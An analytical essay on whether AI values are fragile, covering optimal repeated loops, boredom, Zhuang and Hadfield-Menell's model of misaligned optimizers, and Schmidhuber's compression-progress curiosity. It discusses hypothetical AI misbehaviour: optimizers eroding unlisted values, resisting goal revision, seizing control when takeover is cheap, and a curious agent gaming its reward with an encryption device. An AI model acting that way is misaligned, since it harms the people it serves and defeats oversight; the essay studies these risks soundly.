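Suppose an agent has nothing left to learn. Its world has a finite number of states, each action leads to one definite next state, and the reward for each action never changes. If the agent wants the highest average reward per step in the long run, one of its best plans is to keep repeating the same loop of states.

In a world with three states, A, B and C, an agent at A can stay there for a reward of 3 or move to B for a reward of 0. Moving from B to C gives a reward of 4, and moving from C back to A gives 8. The loop through all three states gives 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 in three steps, or 4 a step, compared with 3 a step for staying at A, so a far-sighted agent repeats the loop forever. A short-sighted agent would stay at A, because the first step of the loop gives no reward.

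Mixing the loop with staying at A earns less per step than the loop alone. If the agent stays at A for two steps and then goes round the loop once, it earns 18 in five steps, or 3.6 a step. Time is the scarce resource here, and the loop gives the most reward per step, just as the best pattern gave the most value per joule.

In a world with *n* states, any path longer than *n* steps must visit some state twice, and the stretch between the two visits is a loop. We can cut out such loops one at a time until the whole path is split into loops that visit no state twice, plus a leftover of fewer than *n* steps. None of these loops has a higher average reward per step than the best loop, and the leftover makes no difference to the average over a long enough time. So no plan, however varied, can beat the best loop in the long run. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains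 a proof along these lines.

Karp (1978) found an efficient way to calculate the average of the best loop. He worked with costs and looked for the lowest average, but *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) includes the version for rewards. Pick a starting state from which the agent can reach all the others, and let *Dₖ(v)* be the most reward the agent can collect on a path of exactly *k* steps from there to state *v*. The best average is

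max over v of [ min over k < n of (Dₙ(v) − Dₖ(v)) / (n − k) ].

Suppose the agent in the example starts at A. If it is at A after 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps, the most it can have collected is 0, 3, 6 or 12, respectively. The fractions for A are therefore 12/3 = 4, 9/2 = 4.5 and 6/1 = 6, and the smallest is 4. The smallest fraction for B and for C is 3, so the best average is 4, the largest of the three. For a world with *n* states and *m* possible moves, the calculation takes roughly *n* × *m* operations.

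Other methods can be much slower. Zhong and Ye (2026) proved in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that a standard method, in which the agent repeatedly improves its choice in every state at once, can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of states. An agent may therefore have to settle for the best loop it has found. Game-playing AI systems have sometimes settled into loops that their designers did not want.

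This result gives only limited reason to expect a boring future, partly because the best loop can be very long. A world with only 300 on-off switches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a loop that passed through most of them would never repeat in practice. The theorem also assumes that the reward for an action doesn't depend on what the agent did before. If an agent is rewarded for doing things it has never done, the state of the world has to include the agent's whole history. That history never repeats, so the number of states is no longer finite and the argument fails. The theorem does show that some agents with fixed rewards can do as well as possible without endless variety.

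### Is boredom useful to every agent?

Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky's views, objected in the comments on *In Praise of Boredom* that the paperclip maximizer stops exploring only because it has run out of things to find, which he regards as a peculiarity of the example. An agent that searches a large unexplored space efficiently will avoid revisiting what it has already searched, and Tyler calls this behaviour boredom, whether or not the agent feels anything. He considers it a universal instrumental value that evolution approximated in humans and almost any goal-directed machine would acquire without help, partly because getting stuck in a loop is a common way to fail.

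Real search spaces are also enormous. Tyler pointed out elsewhere that learning how to expand through a galaxy would take a very long time because the experiments would have to be so large. One could add that no algorithm can answer every question about what computer programs will do, so an agent could always find another unsolved mathematical problem that might be relevant to making paperclips.

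Yudkowsky answered roughly this point in an interview that Tyler cited in July 2011. He accepted that one kind of boredom would be useful to very different agents, but said it leads to a future that humans would find boring and worthless. Elsewhere he said that the mathematics of exploration doesn't produce anything like human boredom. Tyler replied that this was mostly assertion.

Tyler is right about how agents behave while there is still a lot to discover, and nothing in Yudkowsky's post contradicts him. They disagree about what happens afterwards. An endless supply of problems doesn't settle this, because a problem is worth working on only if the answer might help enough to justify the resources it takes. An agent could even explore forever and use only 2% of its original budget in total, by spending 1% on research in the first era, 0.5% in the second, 0.25% in the third and so on.

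Physics may also limit how much the agent can gain from better methods. Suppose its current method makes 99% of the maximum possible clips per joule. Even a perfect method would raise output by only about 1%, so the agent should never use more than 1% of its remaining energy to look for one. A physical limit is a better reason to expect diminishing returns than Yudkowsky gives in the post, where he more or less assumes them. But the agent could take a very long time to get that close to the limit, and in that time it might invent more than humanity ever has.

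Tyler also said that a gold-mining agent would get bored of unprofitable research but not of digging holes. That seems right, but it supports Yudkowsky's position more than Tyler's, because this kind of boredom would keep the agent from wasting time on research but not from digging forever. Tyler also acknowledged that human boredom is only partly instrumental.

### Lévy flights

One critic of *Value is Fragile* pointed out that fruit flies and the coast guard both search using Lévy flights, which are random paths made up of many short moves and an occasional very long one. The critic argued that they search this way because it is mathematically optimal. If so, boredom approximates the best way of exploring, and a superintelligence would have a better version of it than humans do.

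Lévy flights work well in some models, typically those where targets are rare and the searcher has little idea where they are. A paperclip maximizer might well send out probes in this pattern to look for iron. But a Lévy flight is only a way of moving while searching, and it doesn't determine how long to search or what to do with the iron. A fruit fly that has found food stops to eat. An agent with a good map wouldn't need random jumps, because it could go straight to the nearest deposit.

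### A world that keeps changing

In the bandit problems above, a machine that the agent leaves alone stays the same. If machines can change by themselves, the agent has to go back and check them from time to time, and exploration never ends. The resources needed for research also no longer form a diminishing series, because old discoveries go out of date.

If the best method of making paperclips changes once every thousand years on average, and the agent needs 20 years to find the new one, it will spend about 2% of its time exploring, forever. If the best method changes every 40 years, the agent will spend about half its time exploring. The share depends on how fast the world changes compared with how fast the agent learns.

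A powerful agent can often slow the changes down, for instance by storing its metal somewhere cold and stable. It can also choose methods that work in many conditions. Both are much harder if the changes come from rivals trying to outwit it. A paperclip maximizer that met another expanding civilization might have to keep inventing weapons, defences and ways to bargain for as long as both survived, and this could take most of its resources. I think this is the strongest example of how an agent could explore forever without valuing novelty. It would do so only if the rivalry never ended in victory, a treaty or a stalemate in which neither side had anything useful left to invent.

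### Varied means and a uniform product

Even in a permanent arms race, the agent may change its methods every year, but its goal gives it no reason to vary the paperclips. Similarly, a factory that makes one kind of screw may buy ore from a dozen countries and replace its machines every decade, and its screws will still be identical.

An agent can act in extremely varied ways and still eventually repeat one pattern forever. Yudkowsky allows that a paperclip maximizer "might use quite complicated instrumental policies" for its simple goal. A visitor during its first million years might see strange new machines, original mathematics and a different mining technique on every asteroid, and conclude that the agent loved discovery. To test that conclusion, the visitor would need to see whether the agent still sought novelty when doing so used up resources and taught it nothing.

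Suppose a paperclip maximizer can make a million clips by a familiar method or 999,999 by a new one, and already knows everything it could learn from the new one. It chooses the familiar method, no matter how many times it has used that method before. If both methods make a million clips, it has no preference. Someone who values novelty for its own sake might give up one clip, or many, to do something new.

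## A mind with every human value except dislike of repetition

*Value is Fragile* describes a mind that replays one moment. It lacks boredom but shares almost all the rest of human morality, even the standards people use to revise their morality. That makes it harder to dismiss than the paperclip maximizer, which has nothing in common with people.

In a later interview, Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in which the AI takes stars apart for raw materials and builds civilizations full of minds that live through the most exciting moment possible again and again. One reader asked why the AI would pick the most exciting moment and not the happiest or the most heroic. Another sensibly replied that it would pick whichever moment scored highest on all its remaining values together, so the moment could include love and courage as well as excitement.

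### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky presents the case as an illustration and leaves most of the reasoning to his other essays. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Humans want novelty for its own sake, and a mind could have almost every other human value without this one.
2. To such a mind, a repeated moment is worth as much as a new one.
3. The mind can find the moment with the most value per unit of resources, and it controls everything within reach.
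4. It therefore fills everything within reach with that moment.
5. By human values, a future that consists of one repeated moment is worth almost nothing.
6. So the loss of a single human value can cost almost all the value of the future.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks, because other human values also discourage repetition. Parents want their child to grow up, which a million copies of the child's best afternoon would not achieve. People also want to finish what they start and to find out how the universe works. A mind with these values would care how moments fit together, so its goal would not be a simple sum over moments. It could still repeat one pattern forever, but the pattern might have to be a whole life or a whole history. Removing boredom alone would probably not produce a mind that repeats a single moment.

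Step 5 depends on how much humans value a repetition. Suppose the first copy of any moment has its full value, every later copy has a fraction *f* of that value, and the mind agrees with humans about everything except this discount. The mind has chosen the moment with the most value per joule, so no other use of the same energy could be worth more than 1/*f* times as much to humans. If *f* is a half, the replayed future keeps at least half of the value that was possible. Nearly all of that value can be lost only if *f* is close to zero.

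Many people would say it is close to zero, but not everyone would. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports in *An even deeper atheism* that various friends of his are happy with the idea of repeating the best experiences forever. Readers of *In Praise of Boredom* raised a milder doubt. One pointed out that plenty of people are content to keep winning in the same way year after year, and another that some people play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times and still enjoy it. A third replied that those lives vary more than they seem to from outside, and that people would find a world as static as a video game unbearable. That seems right for most people, but it is a claim about what they can stand, not directly about what is valuable.

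Yudkowsky concludes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals shapes it. The replayed moment supports this only in part. He says that not every missing value would be fatal, but that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be. In another of his examples, machines make real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether such machines are possible.

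### Why one omission could matter so much

An optimizer has no reason to protect anything its goal leaves out. If keeping that thing uses resources that could raise the score, the optimizer has a reason to get rid of all of it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In the model, a human cares about certain attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. The human gives a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes its score on that goal.

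Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal includes. That would increase the robot's score, so the world could not yet have reached its final state.

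One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the overall value is the sum of the four. The limit is that the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximize only revenue plus engagement. Suppose the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the system shifts resources away from both at the same rate:

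| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Value to designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first because revenue and engagement were too low. It then goes past the best mixture and leaves the designers worse off than when they started. Its own score rises throughout, so the designers couldn't tell from that score that anything was wrong.

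Even so, the designers in this example keep about 70% of the best possible value. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one attribute missing from the robot's goal must be able to fall very far. The robot will then eventually push the human's utility below any given level. This holds however the robot searches, and for every goal that leaves out an attribute, provided the robot's score rises with each attribute the goal includes.

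A case with two attributes shows how this can happen. Let *e* be excitement and *v* be variety, with *e* + *v* at most 0, and let the human's utility be

U = 2 − 2⁻ᵉ − 2⁻ᵛ.

The human does best at *e* = *v* = 0, where U = 0. A robot that cares only about excitement will keep trading variety for it. At *e* = 1 and *v* = −1, U is −0.5. At *e* = 10 and *v* = −10, it is about −1,022. More excitement can never add more than 1 to U, while each further unit of lost variety lowers U by twice as much as the one before.

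The first theorem is more useful than the second for the replayed moment. It explains why variety would disappear if variety reduces value. It does here, because any moment other than the best one yields a little less per joule. Once every moment is the same, there is no variety left to lose, and no theorem about optimization can establish how bad that state is. That depends on how much a repetition is worth, the fraction *f* above.

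Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is for the robot to leave unchanged every attribute that its goal doesn't include. Any gain in the robot's score is then a real gain for the human, and such an AI would preserve today's variety even if nobody had thought to include variety in its goal. This is difficult because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that no one has listed.

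The other remedy is to keep changing the goal. If the robot might do enormous damage for a tiny gain, the only safe course is to switch it off immediately. But if it reduces an attribute left out of its goal only when that frees resources for one that is included, people can make steady progress. They include the attributes that currently matter most to them per unit of resources, and revise the list as the world changes. When variety became scarce, it would move up the list. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and lets them revise its goal. The mind in Yudkowsky's example does neither. It already controls everything, and adding a dislike of repetition would lower its score by its current values.

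### What counts as the same thing again

The obvious repair is to add "avoid repetition" to the mind's values. It is surprisingly hard to say what that means.

*In Praise of Boredom* gives several examples of the problem. Breathing is extremely repetitive, but nobody wants to get bored with it. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers until the end of time is supposed to be boring, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky also imagines a conscious version of the chess computer Deep Blue. It enjoys its life because every game brings new positions and opponents, until one day it gains the ability to watch its own program run. It then sees that the same code evaluates positions and sorts moves the same way every time, so at that level it has never done anything new.

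Yudkowsky argues that people should seek novelty at a middle level, in things like games, stories, jobs and friendships. Below that level are things like breathing and cell division, which nobody could avoid repeating and which support everything else. Above it are things like thinking and learning from evidence, which stay the same but leave room for an immense range of particular thoughts and discoveries. At the middle level, a thing is new, roughly, if a person can still learn something from it. Yudkowsky offers this as an account of how boredom ought to work in the long run, and doubts that it describes boredom as people feel it now.

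One reader suggested a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with what they do unconsciously or only as a means to something else. This one rule covers both breathing and thinking, and also driving a car, which is neither simple nor unavoidable. But it wouldn't help much with the replayed moment, because the mind replays that moment for its own sake.

An agent can intensely dislike repetition and still produce a future that people would call endless repetition, if it counts differences that don't matter to people. Suppose it treats two plays of a game as different whenever any pixel differs. If a screen has 60,000 pixels, and each can be either of two shades that humans can't tell apart, one game level has more than 10^18,000 versions. The agent could play that level for as long as the universe lasted without repeating itself by its own count. Yudkowsky describes aliens like this, whose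 civilization would look to us as if it did one thing over and over.

The opposite mistake is to treat too many different things as the same. Aliens with a broader sense of sameness than ours might watch one human for one day and see no point in watching the rest of us. Yudkowsky thinks their civilization would seem needlessly chaotic to us, because they would never play one game long enough to get good at it.

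The time between repetitions also complicates the rule. A reader of the same essay pointed out that interest in familiar things recovers, so eating strawberries every six months may not become less enjoyable each time. This is true of people, and a sensible rule should probably allow for it. But if interest recovered completely in six months, an agent could satisfy the rule by repeating the same cycle of about 180 superb days forever.

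The rule also has to specify what must not be repeated, and for whom. If it forbids any mind from having the same experience twice, the agent can make a trillion minds that each have it once. If it only forbids minds from noticing a repetition, the agent can erase their memories. Neither loophole would tempt a person with an ordinary dislike of repetition, but an optimizer looks for the highest score its rule allows, so the rule would have to exclude both.

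### Values learned from examples

All of this assumes that somebody writes the values down. Katja Grace questioned that assumption in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019). In the usual stories, she noted, a person tries to describe a good future and forgets something like boredom or consciousness. She suggested that a hundred people working on the description for a hundred years could do better, and that modern AI systems mostly learn from examples anyway. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a system trained on many pictures of faces will usually include them, even if it gets other details wrong. Grace expected a system that learned about human flourishing from examples to make similarly mild mistakes.

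Critics of the comparison, including Soares, reply that the test should be the most face-like image the system can find, not a typical generated face, because an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest. That image may look nothing like a face if the search is for whatever most strongly activates the part of the system that recognizes faces. Defenders answer that nobody generates faces that way, and that an AI could also plan by choosing among realistic futures, which would keep its plans close to the examples it learned from. But a very good future might be unlike any of those examples, and a system that stayed close to them might not find it.

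Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI needs a less accurate idea of a cat to recognize cats in unusual photographs than to produce the most cat-like image possible. He hopes that safe AI systems will mostly have to do something like recognition, by noticing when a plan breaks the rules and rejecting it. If so, an AI might not need a perfect theory of variety to avoid endless repetition. It might only need to recognize that people would reject a plan to fill galaxies with copies of one afternoon, and to care that they would.

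Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect human-like concepts in current systems. They first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have to understand ideas like honesty and helpfulness long before their training ends. This makes their motives more likely to form around such ideas, though he accepts that a system can understand a value without sharing it. His examples don't include boredom, but the same reasoning should apply. People write a great deal about being bored, so a language model will almost certainly learn what boredom is. That doesn't mean it will come to want novelty, since it could write well about tedium just by predicting what people would say.

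Yudkowsky no longer expects an AI like the one in his example, which shares most human values and lacks only one or two. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too poor to produce one. He now expects an AI whose goals look roughly right on the training examples but are best satisfied by outcomes far from what anyone hoped for. This view is more pessimistic than the one in *Value is Fragile*, but it makes the replayed moment less of a forecast.

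### A faint dislike of repetition

Learning from examples might also produce a mind that dislikes repetition, but much less than people do. The earlier arithmetic about diminishing returns can show how much that would help. Suppose pattern X yields *r* times as much value per joule as pattern Y, and the agent raises the value it gets from each pattern to a power *a* before adding the two. If *a* = 0.5, this is the square root from before. If *a* = 1, the agent has no dislike of repetition at all. For any *a* below 1, the agent divides its energy between X and Y in the ratio

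x/y = r^(a/(1−a)).

The share of its energy that goes to X is then as follows.

| *a* | X is 1% better than Y | X is twice as good as Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.9 | 52.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.99 | 72.8% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Even a very faint dislike of repetition keeps two patterns in the world if they are almost equally good, but it has almost no effect if one is clearly better. A learned dislike doesn't have to match the human one exactly, which supports Grace's argument against the idea that any error ruins everything.

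A mind with a faint dislike of repetition would choose the variety that loses the least value. The moments closest in value to the best moment may be slight variations on it, such as the same party with different wallpaper. If the mind counted the wallpaper as a real difference, it would produce a great many parties and very little else. What the mind counts as repetition may therefore matter more than how strongly it dislikes repetition.

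### How hard the agent optimizes

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people who debated Grace's post were often answering different questions. He reads "value is fragile" as a claim about how much worse the future gets if one changes the motives of whoever shapes it. The amount depends on which changes one considers and what happens afterwards. He agrees that a utility maximizer whose makers forgot to include variety might repeat one experience forever. But the same flawed goal could do much less harm in a system that optimizes mildly, or in a society that can correct its mistakes.

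A quantilizer, one proposed kind of mild optimizer, takes a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might make, and picks at random from the best 1% instead of choosing the plan with the highest score. This makes any particular plan at most 100 times as likely as it was originally. If one in a billion of the ordinary plans would fill the galaxy with a single moment, the quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in ten million tries. But it also gives up any brilliant plan that people would almost never think of.

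Turner also mentions a bound that seems at first to show that value isn't fragile. If an agent's score for each step is never wrong by more than ε, the agent loses at most 2ε per step compared with the best plan, because it can overrate its chosen plan by at most ε per step and underrate the best plan by at most ε per step. For example, if steps score from 0 to 100 and the agent is never off by more than 1, it loses at most 2 points out of 100 per step.

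The mind that replays one moment is outside this bound. It gives the millionth replay 100 points, while a person who hates repetition might give it 0, so its error there would be 100. It lacks only one human value, yet the futures it would choose could hardly be further from those humans would choose. One commenter on Grace's post made the general point that two sets of values can be close by one measure and far apart by another, and that nobody knows which measure matters for AI. A learned goal could be accurate to within a point on every moment anyone has ever lived and still be very wrong about the millionth copy.

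Grace also doubted that an AI could act on its goal unopposed. If AI systems spread gradually through the economy, people could notice that things were becoming repetitive and change the systems. The outcome would then depend on whether people corrected the systems as fast as the systems gained influence. She pointed out that powerful groups, such as corporations and political movements, already have aims that differ from most people's, and that laws and social pressure restrain them, if imperfectly.

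### Whose boredom should the mind share?

The usual theoretical argument for fragility compares two scoring rules that agree in familiar situations. An optimizer searches a far larger space of possibilities, where the rules may no longer agree. The possibility that scores highest under one rule could then score no better than a random possibility under the other. Carlsmith says nobody has worked this argument out rigorously, and that it needs a better account of when the rules stop agreeing. He also notes exceptions, such as a value system focused mainly on preventing suffering, which a wide range of futures could satisfy.

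In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith points out that if the argument applies to AI, it should apply to other people too. From Yudkowsky's point of view, Carlsmith's friends who are content with repetition would be something like paperclip maximizers. Even two people who both wanted to fill the universe with pleasure might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each might see the other's ideal future as a waste. Perhaps humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith regards this as a convenient assumption that still needs a defence. The philosopher William MacAskill has raised related worries about human moral mistakes.

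The mind that replays one moment might value a human future highly, even if people saw almost no value in its future. If the other moments people would choose are all at least 99% as good per joule by its own values, it would rate a varied human future at least 99% as good as the best possible one. It would then have little to gain by taking control, which would offer some protection if a takeover were risky. But Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume a superintelligence could take over with almost no risk or effort, and in that case the last 1% would be reason enough to do it.

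Learned values make the original story less likely but not impossible. A mind that shares most human values but has no dislike of repetition still seems coherent, though its other values might lead it to repeat a pattern larger than a single moment. This counts against the claim that a love of novelty comes automatically with the rest of human morality. The case is much weaker as a prediction about AI, because a system that learns from people will probably acquire some capacity for boredom.

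An AI could easily learn to be bored only by repetition within a human life. People have firm opinions about hearing the same joke twice, and they often write about it. Very few have an opinion about the trillionth copy of a happy afternoon, in a galaxy that nobody from the other copies will ever visit, and those few disagree. An AI could match human judgment in every case it had seen and still regard those distant copies much as people regard breathing, as repetition that nobody needs to mind.

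## Agents that want novelty and still settle on one device

A mind without boredom might repeat itself forever, and an obvious remedy is to build in curiosity. Schmidhuber has worked on this since 1990, partly to help learning machines explore when the rewards for their real task are rare. His machines earn an extra reward for finding something new. An agent that maximizes this reward wants novelty for its own sake, much like the curious machines some people expect and hope for. Its future would depend on how the reward measures novelty.

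### Rewarding surprise

In the first version, the agent learned to predict its next observation and earned a reward proportional to its errors. Schmidhuber assumed that a large error meant there was something to learn. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), his main statement of the later theory, points out that errors can also stay high because the data are random or because the predictor isn't powerful enough to improve. The agent will then concentrate on those data.

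*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes what is now called the noisy TV problem, in which an agent gets stuck in front of a television showing static. Suppose the screen has 1,000 pixels, each black or white at random. Every frame gives the agent 1,000 bits of prediction error, however long it watches. A room with a layout it can learn gives 1,000 bits on the first visit and half as much on each visit as on the one before, so the total can never exceed 2,000. Three frames of static therefore reward the agent more than the room ever can.

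In 1991 Schmidhuber began to reward improvement in the predictions instead. The agent then gets no reward from the static, because its predictions there never improve, while the room gives it 500, then 250, and so on. In the new system, a second network learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. Noise gave the predictor wildly varying targets but hardly changed it in the long run, and the second network could learn to predict this.

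Another approach rewards the agent for seeing things it has rarely seen before. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that such an agent eventually visits everything equally often, and its learning stalls. If there are too many things to visit, the reward depends on which of them the designer treats as the same.

### Compression progress

The later theory is about compression. Someone who has noticed a regularity in some data can store them in fewer bits, and Schmidhuber calls data more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits that observer needs. If *B* is this beauty, the data *D* are interesting to observer *O* at time *t* in proportion to how fast *B* is rising:

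I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t)) / ∂t.

For an agent that acts in steps, the simplest version of the reward is

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h).

Here *h* is everything the agent has observed and done up to step *t* + 1, *p*(*t*) and *p*(*t* + 1) are its old and new compressors, and *C* is the number of bits each one needs to encode *h*. The agent has to test both compressors on the same history, so it gets no reward just for receiving data that is easy to compress.

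Newton's law of gravity is Schmidhuber's standard example of a discovery. It takes only a few symbols to write down, yet it shortens the record of every falling apple. Einstein's theory then saved more bits by explaining where Newton's predictions were slightly off. An agent in a dark room can't get better at compressing what it sees because it can already predict everything, and an agent watching static can't because static is unpredictable.

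Schmidhuber thinks the same reward explains art. A listener should choose a song with a pattern they can learn quickly, rather than one they have just heard ten times or one so strange that it sounds like noise. Painters and comedians combine familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than its parts do separately. He remembers learning to juggle three balls as an adult and seeing an "idiotic grin" in the mirror whenever he improved.

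He also argues that every intelligent system with goals should want to compress its history, because regularities in the past help it plan. This is an argument for curiosity as a means to those goals. He accepts that an ideal learner with enough computing power would work out when curiosity was useful. He would still build curiosity in, because real machines have limited computing power and would take too long to learn this from scratch.

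### The encryption device

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The *Singularity Summit* page of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, lists Schmidhuber's talk as "Compression progress: The algorithmic principle behind curiosity and creativity". Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, recalls in a 2016 lecture (in MIRI's *AI Alignment*) that Schmidhuber offered compression as the one utility function an AI would need. During the questions after Schmidhuber's talk, Yudkowsky suggested a machine that would satisfy this function far better than science or art.

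With a million-bit stream and a 256-bit key, it would work like this:

1. The device takes a stream of a million 1s, encrypts it with a fresh random key, and shows the agent the result. Without the key, the agent can't tell this from a million coin flips, so it stores all 1,000,000 bits.
2. The device reveals the key.
3. The agent decrypts the stream and finds nothing but 1s. It can now replace the whole stream with the key and an instruction to encrypt a million 1s. If it already has the cipher program from an earlier round, this takes perhaps 300 bits, 256 of them for the key.
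4. The agent's record has shrunk by about 999,700 bits, and the device starts again with a new key.

(If both compressors have to store the key as well, because it is now part of the history, the gain is 256 bits larger.)

An agent can't save more bits than it observes, so its lifetime reward is at most one bit per bit observed, and the device gives 99.97% of that. Data can get this close to the limit only by looking completely random at first and completely regular later, and natural data rarely do either. For example, film of a falling apple is partly predictable before anyone understands gravity and still partly unpredictable afterwards.

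The agent adds up its rewards over its whole life, and the millionth round brings as much reward as the second. These are close to the conditions under which tiling is the best plan. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of experience at about 100,000 bits a second. At that rate, an agent could watch a new stream every ten seconds, or 300 million of them in three billion seconds, his upper figure for a human life. With more energy, it could build more sensors, memory and devices. It would never see the same key twice, so by its own measure it would never repeat itself, but people judge repetition at a different level and would see one machine doing one thing.

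Humans would score poorly on this measure, contrary to Musk's hope that a curious AI would find humanity more interesting than anything else. A person is partly predictable and partly noisy, so no one could provide close to one bit of progress per bit observed.

Schmidhuber's paper makes a more modest proposal than the one Yudkowsky remembers from the talk. It combines the curiosity reward with an external reward for doing a task, for instance by adding the two. But adding them wouldn't help much if a round with the device gave a reward of a million and the task gave a reward of ten.

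### Does the trick keep working?

In the first round, the agent discovers that apparent noise can hide a regular stream. Whether later rounds still earn it a reward depends on what counts as the compressor and how the agent measures the resources the compressor uses.

| What the agent measures | Reward for one more round |
|---|---|
| Fall in the size of its stored record | About 999,700 bits |
| Length of the shortest program it can write for its history, with running time free | Almost nothing |
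| Program length plus the logarithm of running time | About 240 bits, or up to about 500,000 with a longer key |
| Improvement in a general compressor, with the key in the history both times | Nothing |

The second and third rows draw on work by Moshe Looks, then at Google. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), Looks credits Steve Rayhawk with making a nearly identical objection in 2009. In Rayhawk's version, a program turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random, and the agent later gets the seed.

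Looks argues that the objection disappears if only program length counts. Before learning the key, an agent that understands the device can write a program that stores the first few hundred bits of the encrypted stream, tries every possible key until one fits, and then regenerates the rest. This program is about as short as one that contains the key, so learning the key barely shortens the agent's program. The program would take extremely long to run, but running time doesn't count under this measure. Looks acknowledges that this argument doesn't help much, because Schmidhuber's theory is meant for agents with limited computing power.

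Schmidhuber also offers a measure that adds the logarithm of running time to program length, so halving the time counts the same as shortening the program by one bit. Looks finds that the agent gains very little from the seed under this measure. But he considers sequences exponentially longer than their seeds, and just writing out such a sequence takes almost as long as searching for the seed. With a 256-bit key and a million-bit stream, searching for the key might take around 2²⁶⁴ steps and decryption only about 2²⁰, so the key saves roughly 240 bits.

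An optimizer would respond by lengthening the key. If no attack on the cipher beats trying every key, a stream with a *k*-bit key takes about 2*k* bits to encode before the agent learns the key and *k* bits afterwards. The gain is therefore about *k*, until 2*k* reaches the full million bits and storing the raw stream takes no more space. The best key is 500,000 bits long and saves about 500,000 bits. The time penalty halves the device's reward, but the device may well still be the most rewarding thing in the universe to observe.

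The last row gives the best defence of Schmidhuber. Suppose the compressor is a general skill, like a trained network, and the keys are only data. Once the agent has learned how the device works, its old compressor can already shrink any stream whose key is in the history. The new compressor does no better, so the agent gets no further reward from the device.

This reading creates another difficulty, because a better general compressor has less left to learn from anything, including science. No general method finds the shortest program for any given data, so the compressor may always have room to improve, but the improvements could become extremely slow. The agent would then look for whatever its compressor could still learn most quickly, which might be a long series of arbitrary puzzles. For example, it could generate a random table of 1,000 ten-bit entries and show itself the table a hundred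 times. If its compressor is a network that has to be retrained for each table, learning the table saves up to 990,000 bits, and the agent can then generate another. A better compressor would detect the repetition on the second showing and gain nothing, so the puzzles would have to suit the particular learner's weaknesses.

Yudkowsky's account of the exchange doesn't include an answer from Schmidhuber, and no published reply is known. Schmidhuber probably knew of the objection by 2010, since Looks thanks him and Rayhawk for discussions. Schmidhuber (2010) restates the theory and says that a pattern is novel to an observer who didn't know the regularity at first but "is able to learn it". He could perhaps have answered that an agent which is given a key hasn't learned anything. But this answer wouldn't cover a version in which only the first 20 bits of each key are random and the agent has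 to find them by trial and error. The agent would work out every key itself, and the game would be just as monotonous.

### Predicting where progress will come

In May 2026, Herrmann and Schmidhuber returned to compression progress with a different objection, that the known measures mostly show how much an agent has learned only once it has done the work. An agent that chooses its own problems needs to know in advance which ones are worth the effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future progress, and ask how well past progress predicts it.

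They imagine plotting the length of the shortest description of some data against the effort allowed for finding it. Each breakthrough is a drop in the curve. They then suppose that the data come from a random source and prove that the chance of another drop depends mainly on the length of the stall since the last one. If the stall has length *s*, the chance is roughly

2⁻ˢ,

give or take a factor that can grow as a power of the length of the data. Each extra unit of stall therefore halves the chance of any further progress. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. The units aren't seconds, however. Converting them into running time requires the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it halts, which grows faster than any computable function.

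The amount left to gain depends on the source. If the source produces random bits directly, another drop after a long stall is expected to save only about 2 bits. If it produces random programs and runs them, the expected saving is much larger. For example, a description that is 1,000 bits long when the search has reached complexity 100 has an expected final length of about 550 bits. A third source, which penalizes slow programs, leaves almost no expected progress.

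To test this at realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain length on three very simple kinds of computer (about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs). Expected progress again fell as the stall grew longer, though penalizing slow programs made less difference than the theory predicted.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber don't mention encryption, but their results bear on it. To an agent that doesn't know about the key, an encrypted stream seems impossible to compress further, until the key appears and almost the whole description disappears at once. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because late drops are rare but not impossible in data from these random sources, and an agent that builds its own device isn't drawing data at random. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also accept that an agent can learn from experience which kinds of data tend to lead to progress, so after a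 few rounds it would expect the next key.

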